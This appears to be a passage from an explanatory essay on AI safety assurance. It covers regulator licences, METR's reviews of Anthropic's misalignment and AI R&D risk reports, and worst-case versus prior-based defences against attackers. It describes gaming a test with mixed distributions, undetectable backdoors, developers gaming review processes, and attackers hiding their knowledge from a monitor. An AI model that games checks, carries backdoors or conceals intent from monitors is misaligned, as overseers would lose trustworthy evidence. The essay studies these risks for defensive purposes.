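I think the obstacle is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the argument about filters applies to a licence whose payoff depends on a single test result. With many independent requests, a regulator could estimate the failure rate under each attack separately and see that the mixture differs from both X and Y.

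A provider can also use a mixture to get round a rule without improving the underlying models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues simulated a provider that offered an equal mixture of three prohibited distributions of results. A regulator that compared the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately granted the provider a profitable licence, because the mixture matched none of them. A regulator that also prohibited all mixtures of the three did not.

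They also tested licences on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. One classifier often relied on the background, because most water birds in the training photographs appeared over water. Another relied on it much less. As the evidence accumulated, the second classifier earned the maximum payment of 250, while the first classifier never recovered its entry fee of 15.

These guarantees rely only on incentives, since the licences don't physically stop anyone from releasing an unsafe system. A provider with an unsafe system stays out only if it knows its own evidence distribution, cares about expected profit and has no other reason to enter. A company that wants prestige, or a government that wants the system whatever it costs, might pay the fee and hope to pass. The regulator's evidence must also reflect real use, which it won't if the developer has planted an undetectable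 backdoor.

### Evaluators with inside access

An evaluator can also ask to see what the developer knows. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026, under two sets of terms. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed.

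Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

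METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. So METR agreed with the expected-case claim but did not think the evidence could exclude the bad case. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had not seen the examples could not check this.

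For a second assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model.

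METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure.

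Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark index but not most of what persuaded METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress. He took METR to be implying that the full case was stronger than the public one, which readers can't confirm.

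On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close to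 two and how uncertain that estimate was. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The terms of access affect how much a reader can learn from a review. If a developer can secretly veto a review, readers see only the reviews it was willing to allow, just as they see only the clean test out of five. The November terms were better in this respect, because readers at least knew that evidence was missing and roughly what it concerned. But Anthropic had a believable commercial reason for the gaps, so unravelling didn't work and readers couldn't treat them as a sign of bad news.

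Readers also have to trust that METR saw a fair selection of the evidence. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. Longer access and interviews make gaming harder but don't rule it out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She writes that companies seldom make claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have not settled how to measure the risk. Two evaluators with full access could therefore read the same evidence and still disagree about how safe a system is.

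## Do worst-case safety claims require a common prior?

Two people who disagree about which attacks are likely can still agree on a worst-case bound. In the two-filter game, type 1 attackers use only attack 1 and type 2 attackers use only attack 2. The developer thinks 90% of attackers are type 1, so she expects filter X to fail 15% of the time. An evaluator who thinks only 20% are type 1 would expect X to fail 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50% of the time.

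| Defence | Failure rate against type 1 | Failure rate against type 2 | Developer expects | Evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter X | 10% | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Filter Y | 50% | 20% | 47% | 26% |
| Random mix | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The developer wants to run X and the evaluator wants her to run Y, so neither thinks the mix is the best choice. But both accept that the mix fails at most 35% of the time. That limit holds against each type separately, so it doesn't depend on how common each type is.

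### What each claim depends on

This works for any bound that covers every type. Let r(t) be the probability that a fixed defence fails against type t, and suppose that r(t) ≤ b for every t. Then for any prior π over the types,

expected risk = Σ π(t) r(t) ≤ Σ π(t) b = b

because the probabilities in π add up to 1. The converse is also true. A prior can put all its weight on a single type, so a bound that holds under every prior must hold for every type.

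The proof assumes that the defence stays the same whatever the prior, so the 35% cap no longer applies to a developer who switches to X because of her prior. The prior must also assign zero probability to types outside the attack set.

Which defence is best depends on whether the developer wants to minimise worst-case or expected risk. The mix has the lowest worst-case risk of any defence in the game, and nobody needs a prior to work that out. To find the defence with the lowest expected risk, the developer needs only her own prior, which can be rough.

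An attacker's choice is harder to predict. Suppose the developer is running X, and the attacker can use either attack but can't see which filter is running. Attack 2 is his better choice if he thinks X is more than 37.5% likely, so his decision depends on his beliefs about the developer. If he thinks she expects mostly type 1 attackers, he will expect X and use attack 2, which will succeed 60% of the time. If he thinks she agrees with the evaluator, he will expect Y and use attack 1, which will succeed only 10% of the time against X.

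| Claim | Beliefs it depends on |
|---|---|
| The mix fails at most 35% of the time | None |
| No other defence has a lower worst-case risk | None |
| X has the lowest expected risk | The developer's prior over types |
| The attacker will use attack 2 | The attacker's beliefs about the defence |
| Both sides will play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium | A common prior, or something else that brings their expectations into line |

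The earlier models' results fit into the same table. The cap of 3.7 harmful acts in the testing game doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Truong and colleagues' bound on society's loss depends on the developer's beliefs about the test, but the evaluator doesn't have to share them.

### The least favourable prior is not a belief

The minimax calculation produces a prior, but a worst-case claim does not depend on anyone believing it. In the two-filter game, the least favourable prior is an even split between the two types, and neither the developer nor the evaluator believes this is the true split.

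The least favourable prior can also change without anyone's beliefs changing. Suppose the developer learns nothing new about attackers but improves Y so that it fails 30% of the time against attack 1 instead of 50%. The least favourable share of type 1 attackers rises from one half to two-thirds, and the minimax value falls to about 27%.

Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, make a similar calculation for a game of capture the flag. A blue team is looking for a red team's flag and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is on the right and a 40% chance that it is on the left. The red team knows where it is. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium treats the 60:40 split as common knowledge, so blue's strategy may do badly if red can influence where the flag goes. The worst-case version instead calculates the probabilities that would be worst for blue, and blue need not believe them. Aggarwal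 and How warn that this version can be too cautious, because it concentrates on the hardest location no matter how unlikely it is.

### What a common prior adds

A common prior helps predict behaviour. Suppose both sides in the two-filter game are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Without a common prior, these assumptions don't rule out any pairing of filter and attack. The developer might run X because she expects attack 1. She might expect attack 1 because she thinks the attacker expects Y, and she might think he expects Y because she believes he thinks she expects attack 2. Similar reasoning supports every other pairing, so the failure rate could be 10%, 20%, 50% or 60%.

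With a common prior, the expected failure rate must be 35%. In 1987, Robert Aumann proved that rational players with a common prior play a correlated equilibrium. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) explains this result. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal and takes the best action given what the signal suggests about the other player. For example, drivers at a traffic light each obey the light because the others probably will.

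In the two-filter game, the developer never expects a failure rate above 35%, because she could switch to the mix. The attacker never expects one below 35%, because he could use each attack half the time. If they calculate with the same probabilities, they must both expect 35%. If their probabilities differ, she may expect 10% while he expects 50%, and neither is irrational. So the developer needs a common prior to predict a failure rate of 35%, but not to guarantee that the rate is no higher.

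### The agreement theorem

A common prior also limits how far people can disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

Aumann gives the example of two people who consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is two-thirds, while the other gets tails and thinks it is one-third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging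 revised figures.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the developer puts the probability of a type 1 attacker at 90% and the evaluator puts it at 20%. In every situation compatible with their common knowledge, the developer's figure is 90% whatever she has learned, so under the common prior, the probability of type 1 across all those situations is 90%. The same reasoning with the evaluator's figure gives 20%. The probability under a single prior can't be both, so the two figures can't differ.

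Two people with a common prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that could describe a safety test. There are four equally likely cases, a, b, c and d, and the system is unsafe in a and d. The developer learns only whether the case is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the evaluator learns only whether it is d. If the true case is a, the developer thinks the system is unsafe with probability one-half and the evaluator thinks one-third. Each can work out the other's probability, but these probabilities are not common knowledge. The evaluator can't rule out c, and in c the developer would not know whether the evaluator's probability was one-third or 1.

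The theorem can help two people find out why they disagree. Suppose the developer and the evaluator are judging one attacker. Both started at even odds that the attacker is type 1, and each then saw independent evidence. Hers made the odds nine times higher, and his made them four times lower. If they pool the evidence, the odds are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and both should prefer filter X. But if they have seen the same evidence and started from different priors, they have no new evidence to pool.

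A disagreement that survives a long discussion doesn't prove that the priors differ. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof besides the common prior. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that both update only on truths. Lederman gives examples in which weakening any one of these assumptions lets people with the same prior disagree openly. Aumann himself suggested that disagreements may persist because people who respect each other can still suspect each other of bias.

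### Is a common prior a reasonable assumption?

Economists let each person in a model have their own preferences but usually give everyone the same prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they treat the two differently, since the standard theory of rational choice derives both preferences and probabilities separately for each person.

Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information have no grounds for different probabilities. Others have defended the common-prior assumption on practical grounds, arguing that a theorist who could give each person any prior could explain any behaviour. Hédoin replies that a theorist could do the same by varying preferences, which economists routinely allow to differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes that "anything can happen" without a common prior. In the two-filter game, any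 pairing of filter and attack becomes possible, but the developer can still limit the failure rate to 35%.

Morris's best-known argument against the common prior assumption is that people with a common prior could never openly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman's examples weaken this argument, because one of the other assumptions might be false instead. Financial markets provide similar evidence, since trades based only on differing opinions seem to be common but should not occur with a common prior. If a trader offers to sell a share purely because she thinks it is overpriced, a buyer with the same prior should wonder what she knows.

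In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul questioned whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. He considered two ways to understand a prior. It might be what the players believed at some earlier time, but then there is no obvious reason why they all believed the same thing and knew that they did. Or there might have been no earlier time, in which case the prior is only a mathematical device for describing what they believe now, and it is unclear what it means to say that they share it.

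Aumann replied that the earlier time can be hypothetical. If people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin considers this circular, because the assumption in dispute is that people with the same information have the same probabilities. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, instead characterised versions of the common prior assumption for models that have no earlier stage.

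Bets give the common-prior assumption a meaning in terms of present beliefs. Suppose the developer bets the evaluator $100 at even odds that the next attacker will be type 1. By her probabilities she gains $80 on average, and by his he gains $60, although one can only win what the other loses. Economists have proved that, in models with finitely many possibilities, people have a common prior exactly when it can't be common knowledge that each of them expects to profit from such a bet. So the assumption is false in this case.

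Gul's objection seems particularly strong for anonymous attackers, because a developer and someone she has never met have no shared past in which they could have agreed on how common each type of attacker is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) note the usual reply in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, which is that enough shared experience will remove differences in belief. That is plausible for repeated natural events, but even then, as Hédoin points out, people have to believe that the process producing them is stable. When the events are other people's choices, the right probabilities also depend on what everyone believes about everyone else.

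Suppose the developer and the evaluator both watch 1,000 attacks, of which 900 come from type 1 attackers. If attackers never changed, their forecasts should be much the same. But the evaluator may think that type 2 attackers are waiting until the system holds something worth stealing. He can accept the count and still expect mostly type 2 attacks next year.

### Rules that work whatever people believe

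Robert Wilson, an economist known for his work on auctions, made a related criticism in 1987. He thought game theory was good for analysing rules that everyone actually knows, but he objected to also treating one person's probabilities about another's preferences as common knowledge. He expected the theory to become more realistic only as economists weakened such assumptions. Many economists have since taken this as a call for rules that don't depend on them.

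In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder's best bid depends on what she thinks her rivals will offer. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to her, whatever the others believe or do. A seller who chooses the second-price auction can therefore expect honest bids without knowing anyone's beliefs. Zhang and Zhou (2025) make a similar case for robust rules in public policy, where some kinds of uncertainty are impossible to quantify or too complex to form beliefs about.

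In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas applied this approach to games. In a robust game, players know only that the payoffs lie in some set, and each chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff over that set. Suppose the red team can say only that filter Y fails between 40% and 60% of the time against attack 1. The developer plans for 60%, runs X 44% of the time and gets a cap of about 38%. She doesn't need to decide which figures in the range are more likely.

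The equilibrium of a robust game does require common knowledge that the payoffs come from a particular set and that every player is planning for the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016) describes a version in which the players share a set of possible probability distributions instead. If that set contains only one distribution and the players care only about average payoffs, the game becomes an ordinary Bayesian game. The developer needs none of this common knowledge for her 38% cap, which holds even if the attacker doesn't use worst-case reasoning.

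A regulator who writes rules for developers has a harder problem, because the rules work only if developers choose to follow them, and that choice may depend on what they believe. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied this kind of problem in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), asking when a set of rules will produce the intended result whatever the participants believe about each other and about each other's beliefs.

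A designer who wants rules that work under all beliefs can use ex post implementation. This standard requires that no participant would regret following the rules after learning everyone's type, provided the others follow them too. Such rules work under all beliefs for the same reason that a bound for every type holds under every prior. The question is whether the designer has any other option.

In what Bergemann and Morris call separable environments, a regulator who can't find a rule that works for each type separately can stop looking for one that works under all beliefs. One example is a setting where the designer wants exactly one outcome for each combination of types. Another is a setting where the designer can set payments freely and each participant's payoff is the value of the outcome plus any money received.

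In other settings, if she would accept any of several outcomes, she can sometimes let the participants' beliefs determine which one occurs, and succeed even though no ex post rule exists. The same can happen when payments must balance, for example if a regulator had to return to developers all the fees she collected.

### When the same attacker keeps coming back

So far, we have treated each attack as a separate event. An attacker who returns every day may reveal what he knows, which the developer can use to get better guarantees. In the 1960s, Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed repeated games in which only one side has private information, in research for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

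Suppose an AI system has one serious flaw, either in medicine or in coding. The attacker knows which area is flawed, but the developer doesn't. Each day, the attacker chooses one area to attack and the developer chooses one to monitor. He does harm only if he attacks the flawed area while she is monitoring the other. She can see where he attacked, but not whether he did harm.

If he always attacks the flawed area, she will notice and monitor it every day, so he has to hide what he knows by sometimes attacking the other one. If she picked an area at random each day, he could ignore her and do harm half the time. She can do better by tracking the share of days on which he attacked medicine while she was monitoring coding, and the share on which he attacked coding while she was monitoring medicine.

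She sets a limit for each figure. When only one is over its limit, she monitors that area. When both are over, she picks an area at random, with probabilities proportional to the two excesses. A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 implies that this keeps both figures within their limits in the long run, whatever the attacker does, as long as the square roots of the limits add up to at least 1. The tightest pairs of limits include these:

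| Developer's probability that the flaw is in medicine | Limit on harm if it is in medicine | Limit on harm if it is in coding | Expected harm under her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 9% | 49% | 21% |
| 90% | 1% | 81% | 9% |

Each row shows the pair of limits that is best for that prior, but both limits hold whether or not the prior is right and whether or not the attacker shares it. A developer who is 90% sure that the flaw is in medicine will choose limits of 1% for medicine and 81% for coding. If the flaw turns out to be in coding, the attacker does harm on at most 81% of days in the long run, which is a bad result but a risk she accepted when she chose the limits.

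She can't lower the 9% limit under that prior, because if the attacker ignores what he knows and attacks medicine on 10% of days and coding on the rest, her expected harm is 9% whichever area she monitors. A developer with no prior can choose limits of 25% for both, which gives the lowest worst case. All these limits are long-run averages, so they are little help if one successful attack would be irreversible.

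### Where probabilities come back in

A critic could object that a worst-case claim still relies on probabilities without stating them, since whoever chooses the attack set often leaves an attack out because they judge it unlikely. Suppose a third attack would beat either filter every time. The developer leaves it out because she thinks only one attempt in a thousand will use it, while the evaluator thinks one in twenty will. With the third attack included, the mix fails at most 35.1% of the time by her estimate and at most about 38% by his. Each calculates the limit from their own estimate alone, and both still accept the 35% cap for attacks 1 and 2.

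People assessing a worst-case claim need a shared description of the attack set. If a cap covers "attackers with one week and $10,000", they must be able to tell whether a given attack qualifies, or they will be arguing about different claims. But they can agree on which attacks are in the set without agreeing on how likely any of them is.

The critic is right that a bad choice of attack set can make a true bound useless. If the system faces a thousand attempts, even the developer's estimate implies a 63% chance that somebody uses the third attack. If one success would be catastrophic, she can't justify leaving that attack out of the set by her own prior, let alone the evaluator's.

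Probability also enters through measurement. If the red team measured each of the four failure rates in the two-filter game over 1,000 independent tries, the cap that the developer could state with 95% confidence would be about 38% instead of 35%. This confidence level requires no prior over failure rates, because the method gives a correct cap at least 95% of the time whatever the true rates are. But the developer and the evaluator have to agree that the tries were independent and that the red team tested the strongest versions of both attacks. If the evaluator doubts either, he has a reason to reject the cap that a common prior over types would not remove. He also needs a prior to judge how likely this particular cap is to be true, but it can be his own.

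Priors matter more when someone has to decide which protection is worth buying. Suppose a new filter would fail 10% of the time against either attack and cost $1 million a year. The system faces 1,000 attacks a year, and each failure costs $5,000. The developer, who runs X and expects 150 failures, thinks the new filter would reduce annual failure costs by $250,000. The evaluator expects 500 failures and thinks it would reduce them by $2 million. They can therefore disagree about whether to buy the filter even if they agree on every worst-case figure. Either a common prior or a rule about whose estimate counts would settle the disagreement.

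Deterrence arguments depend on beliefs the most, because they are predictions about what attackers will do. Suppose an attacker gains 10 units from a success and loses 6 if he fails, perhaps because his account is closed. He breaks even at a success rate of 37.5%. If he knows the mix holds him to 35%, he expects to lose 0.4 units per attempt and should give up. If he thinks his chance is 50%, he expects to gain 2 units and will attack.

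The developer therefore has to assume something about the attacker's beliefs, but she doesn't have to assume a common prior over types. He only needs to know roughly how often the defence stops attacks, and she can help him learn this by publishing the mix and her test results. She also needs to know what he stands to gain, because someone who gained 20 units from a success would attack even with a 35% chance of success. To estimate how many attackers will give up, she needs a prior over their gains and beliefs. Hers may be wrong, so more of them may attack than she expected, but each attempt will still succeed at most 35% of the time.

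## What lies between the worst case and a single prior?

A developer who judges defences only by their worst case needs no prior, but one very unlikely type of attacker can determine her choice. In the two-filter game, X fails 10% of the time against type 1 attackers and 60% against type 2, while Y fails 50% and 20% of the time. Suppose a third type beats X 70% of the time and Y 65%. Type 3 is then the worst case for every mix of the filters, so the minimax choice is to run Y all the time, which lowers the worst-case failure rate from 70% with X to 65%. If the developer thinks that 90% of attackers are type 1, only one in 10,000 is type 3 and the rest are type 2, then by her own estimate running Y instead of X raises her expected failure rate from 15% to 47%.

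### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

Objections to the pessimism of considering only the worst possibilities date back to at least 1951, when the statistician Leonard Savage raised one in his review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied worst-case choice. Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount Savage's objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

The rule looks most extreme when one of the options is to do nothing. Suppose releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 30 units of harm if it isn't, while withholding it brings neither. A developer who looks only at worst cases will withhold it, and would do so even if the possible benefit were 10,000 units and the possible harm 1. *Certified Decisions* (2025) states more generally that someone who cares only about worst-case risk, and is unsure enough, will always choose the safe default.

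The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses when such caution is reasonable in *‘We simply do not know’*. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser can't assign probabilities, she cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes she could hardly accept. Sunstein replies that under these conditions the advice to be cautious is close to trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. In real disputes, though, precautions cost a lot. He argues that removing every worst case associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

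Withholding a model can also have a bad worst case. If the model would have found software flaws that criminals will otherwise exploit, the worst-case rule may favour releasing it.

Defenders of worst-case choice can answer that "very unlikely" is itself an estimate. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An adversary makes the estimate even less reliable. Attackers may well switch to a method because a developer has neglected it, whereas a flood does not become more likely because a town has neglected its flood defences. Aggarwal and How call the attackers' response a strategic distribution shift.

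This answer is a good reason not to rely on the figure of one in 10,000, but it does not justify running Y. Even if every attacker became type 3, Y would fail only 5 percentage points less often than X, whereas it would fail 40 points more often if every attacker were type 1. The minimax rule does not account for this difference because it depends only on how bad the worst outcome is, not on how much of it the developer could have avoided.

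### Four rules for the same two filters

Savage's alternative was to minimise the largest regret. Regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice against the actual type. Without type 3, X is 40 points better than Y against type 1, and Y is 40 points better than X against type 2. If the developer runs X with probability p and Y otherwise, her regret is 40(1 − p) points against type 1 and 40p points against type 2. The larger regret is smallest at p = 0.5, where both are 20 points.

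Including type 3 doesn't change the answer. Her regret against type 3 is only 2.5 points at p = 0.5, because neither filter is very effective against it.

A developer who knows something about the attackers, but not enough for a single prior, can use an ambiguity set, which is the set of priors she considers possible. In distributionally robust choice, she picks the defence whose highest expected risk across the set is lowest. Suppose she knows only that at least 70% of attackers are type 1. The worst prior for X then puts exactly 70% on type 1, and X fails 25% of the time under it. No mix of the filters has a lower maximum expected failure rate across these priors.

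| Rule | Chance of running X | Failure against type 1 | Failure against type 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 37.5% | 35% | 35% | Failure rate at most 35% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 30% | 40% | At most 20 points worse than the best filter for the real type |
| Ambiguity set: at least 70% type 1 | 100% | 10% | 60% | Expected failure at most 25% |
| Single prior: 90% type 1 | 100% | 10% | 60% | Expected failure of 15% |

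Like the minimax cap, the regret guarantee needs no prior and fails only if the measurements are wrong or an attack is missing from the game. But it limits only how much more often the developer fails than she would with the best filter for the type she faces. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. They would agree here if the best filter for each type failed equally often. Since type 2 is harder to stop, the regret rule lets the developer fail more often against it, and her failure rate is capped at 40% instead of the 35% she would get under minimax.

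The difference between regret and absolute risk can be serious when the loss is a catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) looks for a fixed division of computing power between research, safety work and customers that does well under 13 assumptions about safety technology. It measures regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with a choice made knowing which assumption is true. A regret of 2 percentage points could mean a 3% chance of catastrophe where 1% was achievable, or a 42% chance where 40% was achievable. A regulator would probably want to stop the project in the second case, even though the regret is the same.

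Regret also depends on which options are available, even ones the developer would never use. Suppose someone offers her a filter Z that fails 90% of the time against type 1 but never against type 2. Her regret against type 2 is now measured from 0% instead of 20%, so the mix that minimizes her worst-case regret changes from half X and half Y to one-quarter X and three-quarters Y. She still never runs Z, and the minimax mix does not change.

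The 25% cap is the lowest in the table, but it is an average over attackers, and X still fails 60% of the time against each type 2 attacker. The cap also depends on type 1's share of attackers staying above 70%, and attackers who can change their methods have a reason to lower that share. If it falls below 50%, X does worse than the minimax mix.

The developer's gain depends on how narrow a set she can defend. A lower limit of 90% type 1 would give her a cap of 15%, but a lower limit of 40% would not improve on the minimax cap, because the set would still include the even split, which is her worst case. Dominitz and Manski call this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", because stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. They also warn against making the set so wide that one ignores credible information.

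Another compromise, considered in *Certified Decisions*, is to minimise a weighted average of worst-case risk and expected risk under a prior. With the developer's 90% prior, X scores better than the minimax mix if she puts more than 56% of the weight on expected risk. This average is neither a failure rate nor a guarantee, so she should still report X's expected risk of 15% and worst-case risk of 60% separately.

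Minimising the largest regret can also lead to less extreme advice than never releasing anything. In the release example, withholding a safe model has a regret of 10 and releasing an unsafe one has a regret of 30. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, the developer minimises her largest regret by releasing the model to a quarter of them, which gives a regret of 7.5 whether or not the model is safe. A partial release doesn't help if a single user could cause all the harm. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026), a paper on policy choice, finds conditions under which doing nothing is the only optimal choice by minimax regret as well as by minimax. In its two simplest models, though, a cautious rule between doing nothing and trusting the estimates often had a worst-case risk close to the minimum, and did much better than doing nothing in most situations.

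### Regret as a training target

The choice of rule matters in training as well as in testing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly all the training mazes, so a mouse that always runs there scores almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, running to the corner loses at most 1% of the highest possible score. Training that maximises the average score may never correct this behaviour, and the mouse will then fail in use wherever the cheese has moved.

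If an adversary instead picks the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, it will choose those with the cheese outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse within 1% of the minimax-regret optimum is also within 1% of the best possible average score under any mix of the mazes considered. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find such a policy. The theorem also assumes that the designer can build the unusual mazes and reward the mouse correctly in them.

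An adversary that simply minimised the mouse's score could fail for the same reason that type 3 distorted the choice of filter. It could keep choosing a maze where the cheese is out of reach, and the mouse would learn nothing from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that worst-case training can produce the wrong goal when even the best policy scores badly in some situations.

### Capture the flag with an informed opponent

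Minimax regret can still give too much weight to an improbable type if the possible regret against it is large. Aggarwal and How address this in their capture-the-flag game, where only the red team knows the flag's location. They classify the blue team's options by how far it trusts its prior:

| Trust in the prior | Rule based on payoff | Rule based on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Bayesian Nash equilibrium | None listed |
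| Local: the true probabilities are close to it | Distributionally robust choice over nearby priors | None listed |
| Coarse: rare types stay rare | Distributionally robust choice over that set | Their new rule, PR-MRE |
| None | Worst case over all types | Minimax regret over all types |

Considering only priors close to the original is a poor way to describe what an opponent might do. With three possible flag locations, a prior of 60%, 10% and 30% could shift to 0%, 5% and 95% if red moves its flag. PR-MRE (probabilistically robust minimax regret) allows such a shift. Blue chooses a threshold δ, and if a group of types has a total prior probability of at most δ, its total must stay at or below δ. The remaining probability can move anywhere. Blue then minimises its largest expected regret over all the allowed priors.

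In the filter example, suppose the developer's prior puts 90% on type 1 and she sets δ at 15%. Type 2 then counts as rare and can make up at most 15% of attackers, so she would run X, with an expected failure rate of at most 17.5%. If she set δ at 5%, type 2 would no longer count as rare, every split would be possible, and she would go back to running each filter half the time. A small change in δ can therefore change the decision.

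In the main experiment, three blue agents had 16 moves to capture a flag that two red agents were defending. The flag was at the end of the left, right or middle corridor, with prior probabilities of 10%, 35% and 55%. With δ at 15%, the left flag had to stay rare. Aggarwal and How trained blue under four rules, against each of three fixed red strategies, and repeated the whole comparison 24 times. A capture scored +1 and a failure −1, so a difference of 0.2 in score is 10 percentage points in the capture rate. Converted in this way, PR-MRE's average results against the three red strategies were:

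| Compared with | Worst-case capture rate | Average capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash | 8 to 11 points higher | Within half a point |
| Minimax regret over all types | 2 to 33 points higher | 1 to 17 points higher |
| Payoff-based choice over the same set | 0 to 2 points lower | 1 to 3 points higher |

Both columns cover only priors under which the left flag stays rare. The worst-case gain over Bayesian Nash is clear for all three red strategies, with no measurable loss on average. But this average is over all the allowed priors, not blue's own. In a small worked example in the same paper, the Bayesian strategy did better when the true probabilities were close to the prior.

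The 33-point gap shows how much ignoring the prior can hurt performance. In one run that Aggarwal and How examine closely, blue used full minimax regret and trained against the left flag at 13 of 14 stages, although that flag was the least likely. Blue then did badly against the other two flags. Against the red strategy based on minimax regret, the difference between the two rules was too small to be sure of.

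Most of the differences in the last row of the table are also within the noise. Aggarwal and How therefore designed a second map to separate the two rules, with the middle flag harder to reach and the right flag easier. Against the one red strategy they report there, PR-MRE had lower worst-case regret and a capture rate about 1 point higher on average, while the payoff-based rule had a worst-case capture rate about 2 points higher. Each rule did better on what it was designed to optimise, so a developer has to choose an objective before comparing the rules.

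The training was approximate, so the learned strategies may lack the guarantees proved for exact ones. The red strategies also did not adapt to the blue team they faced. The larger doubt is whether rare types will stay rare. Aggarwal and How defend this assumption with physical limits, such as terrain that makes some locations impractical for a flag. An AI developer would need a similar reason, such as an attack requiring equipment that few people can get. The developer would not have one if the attack were rare only because nobody had thought of it yet.

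### An adviser that may be hostile

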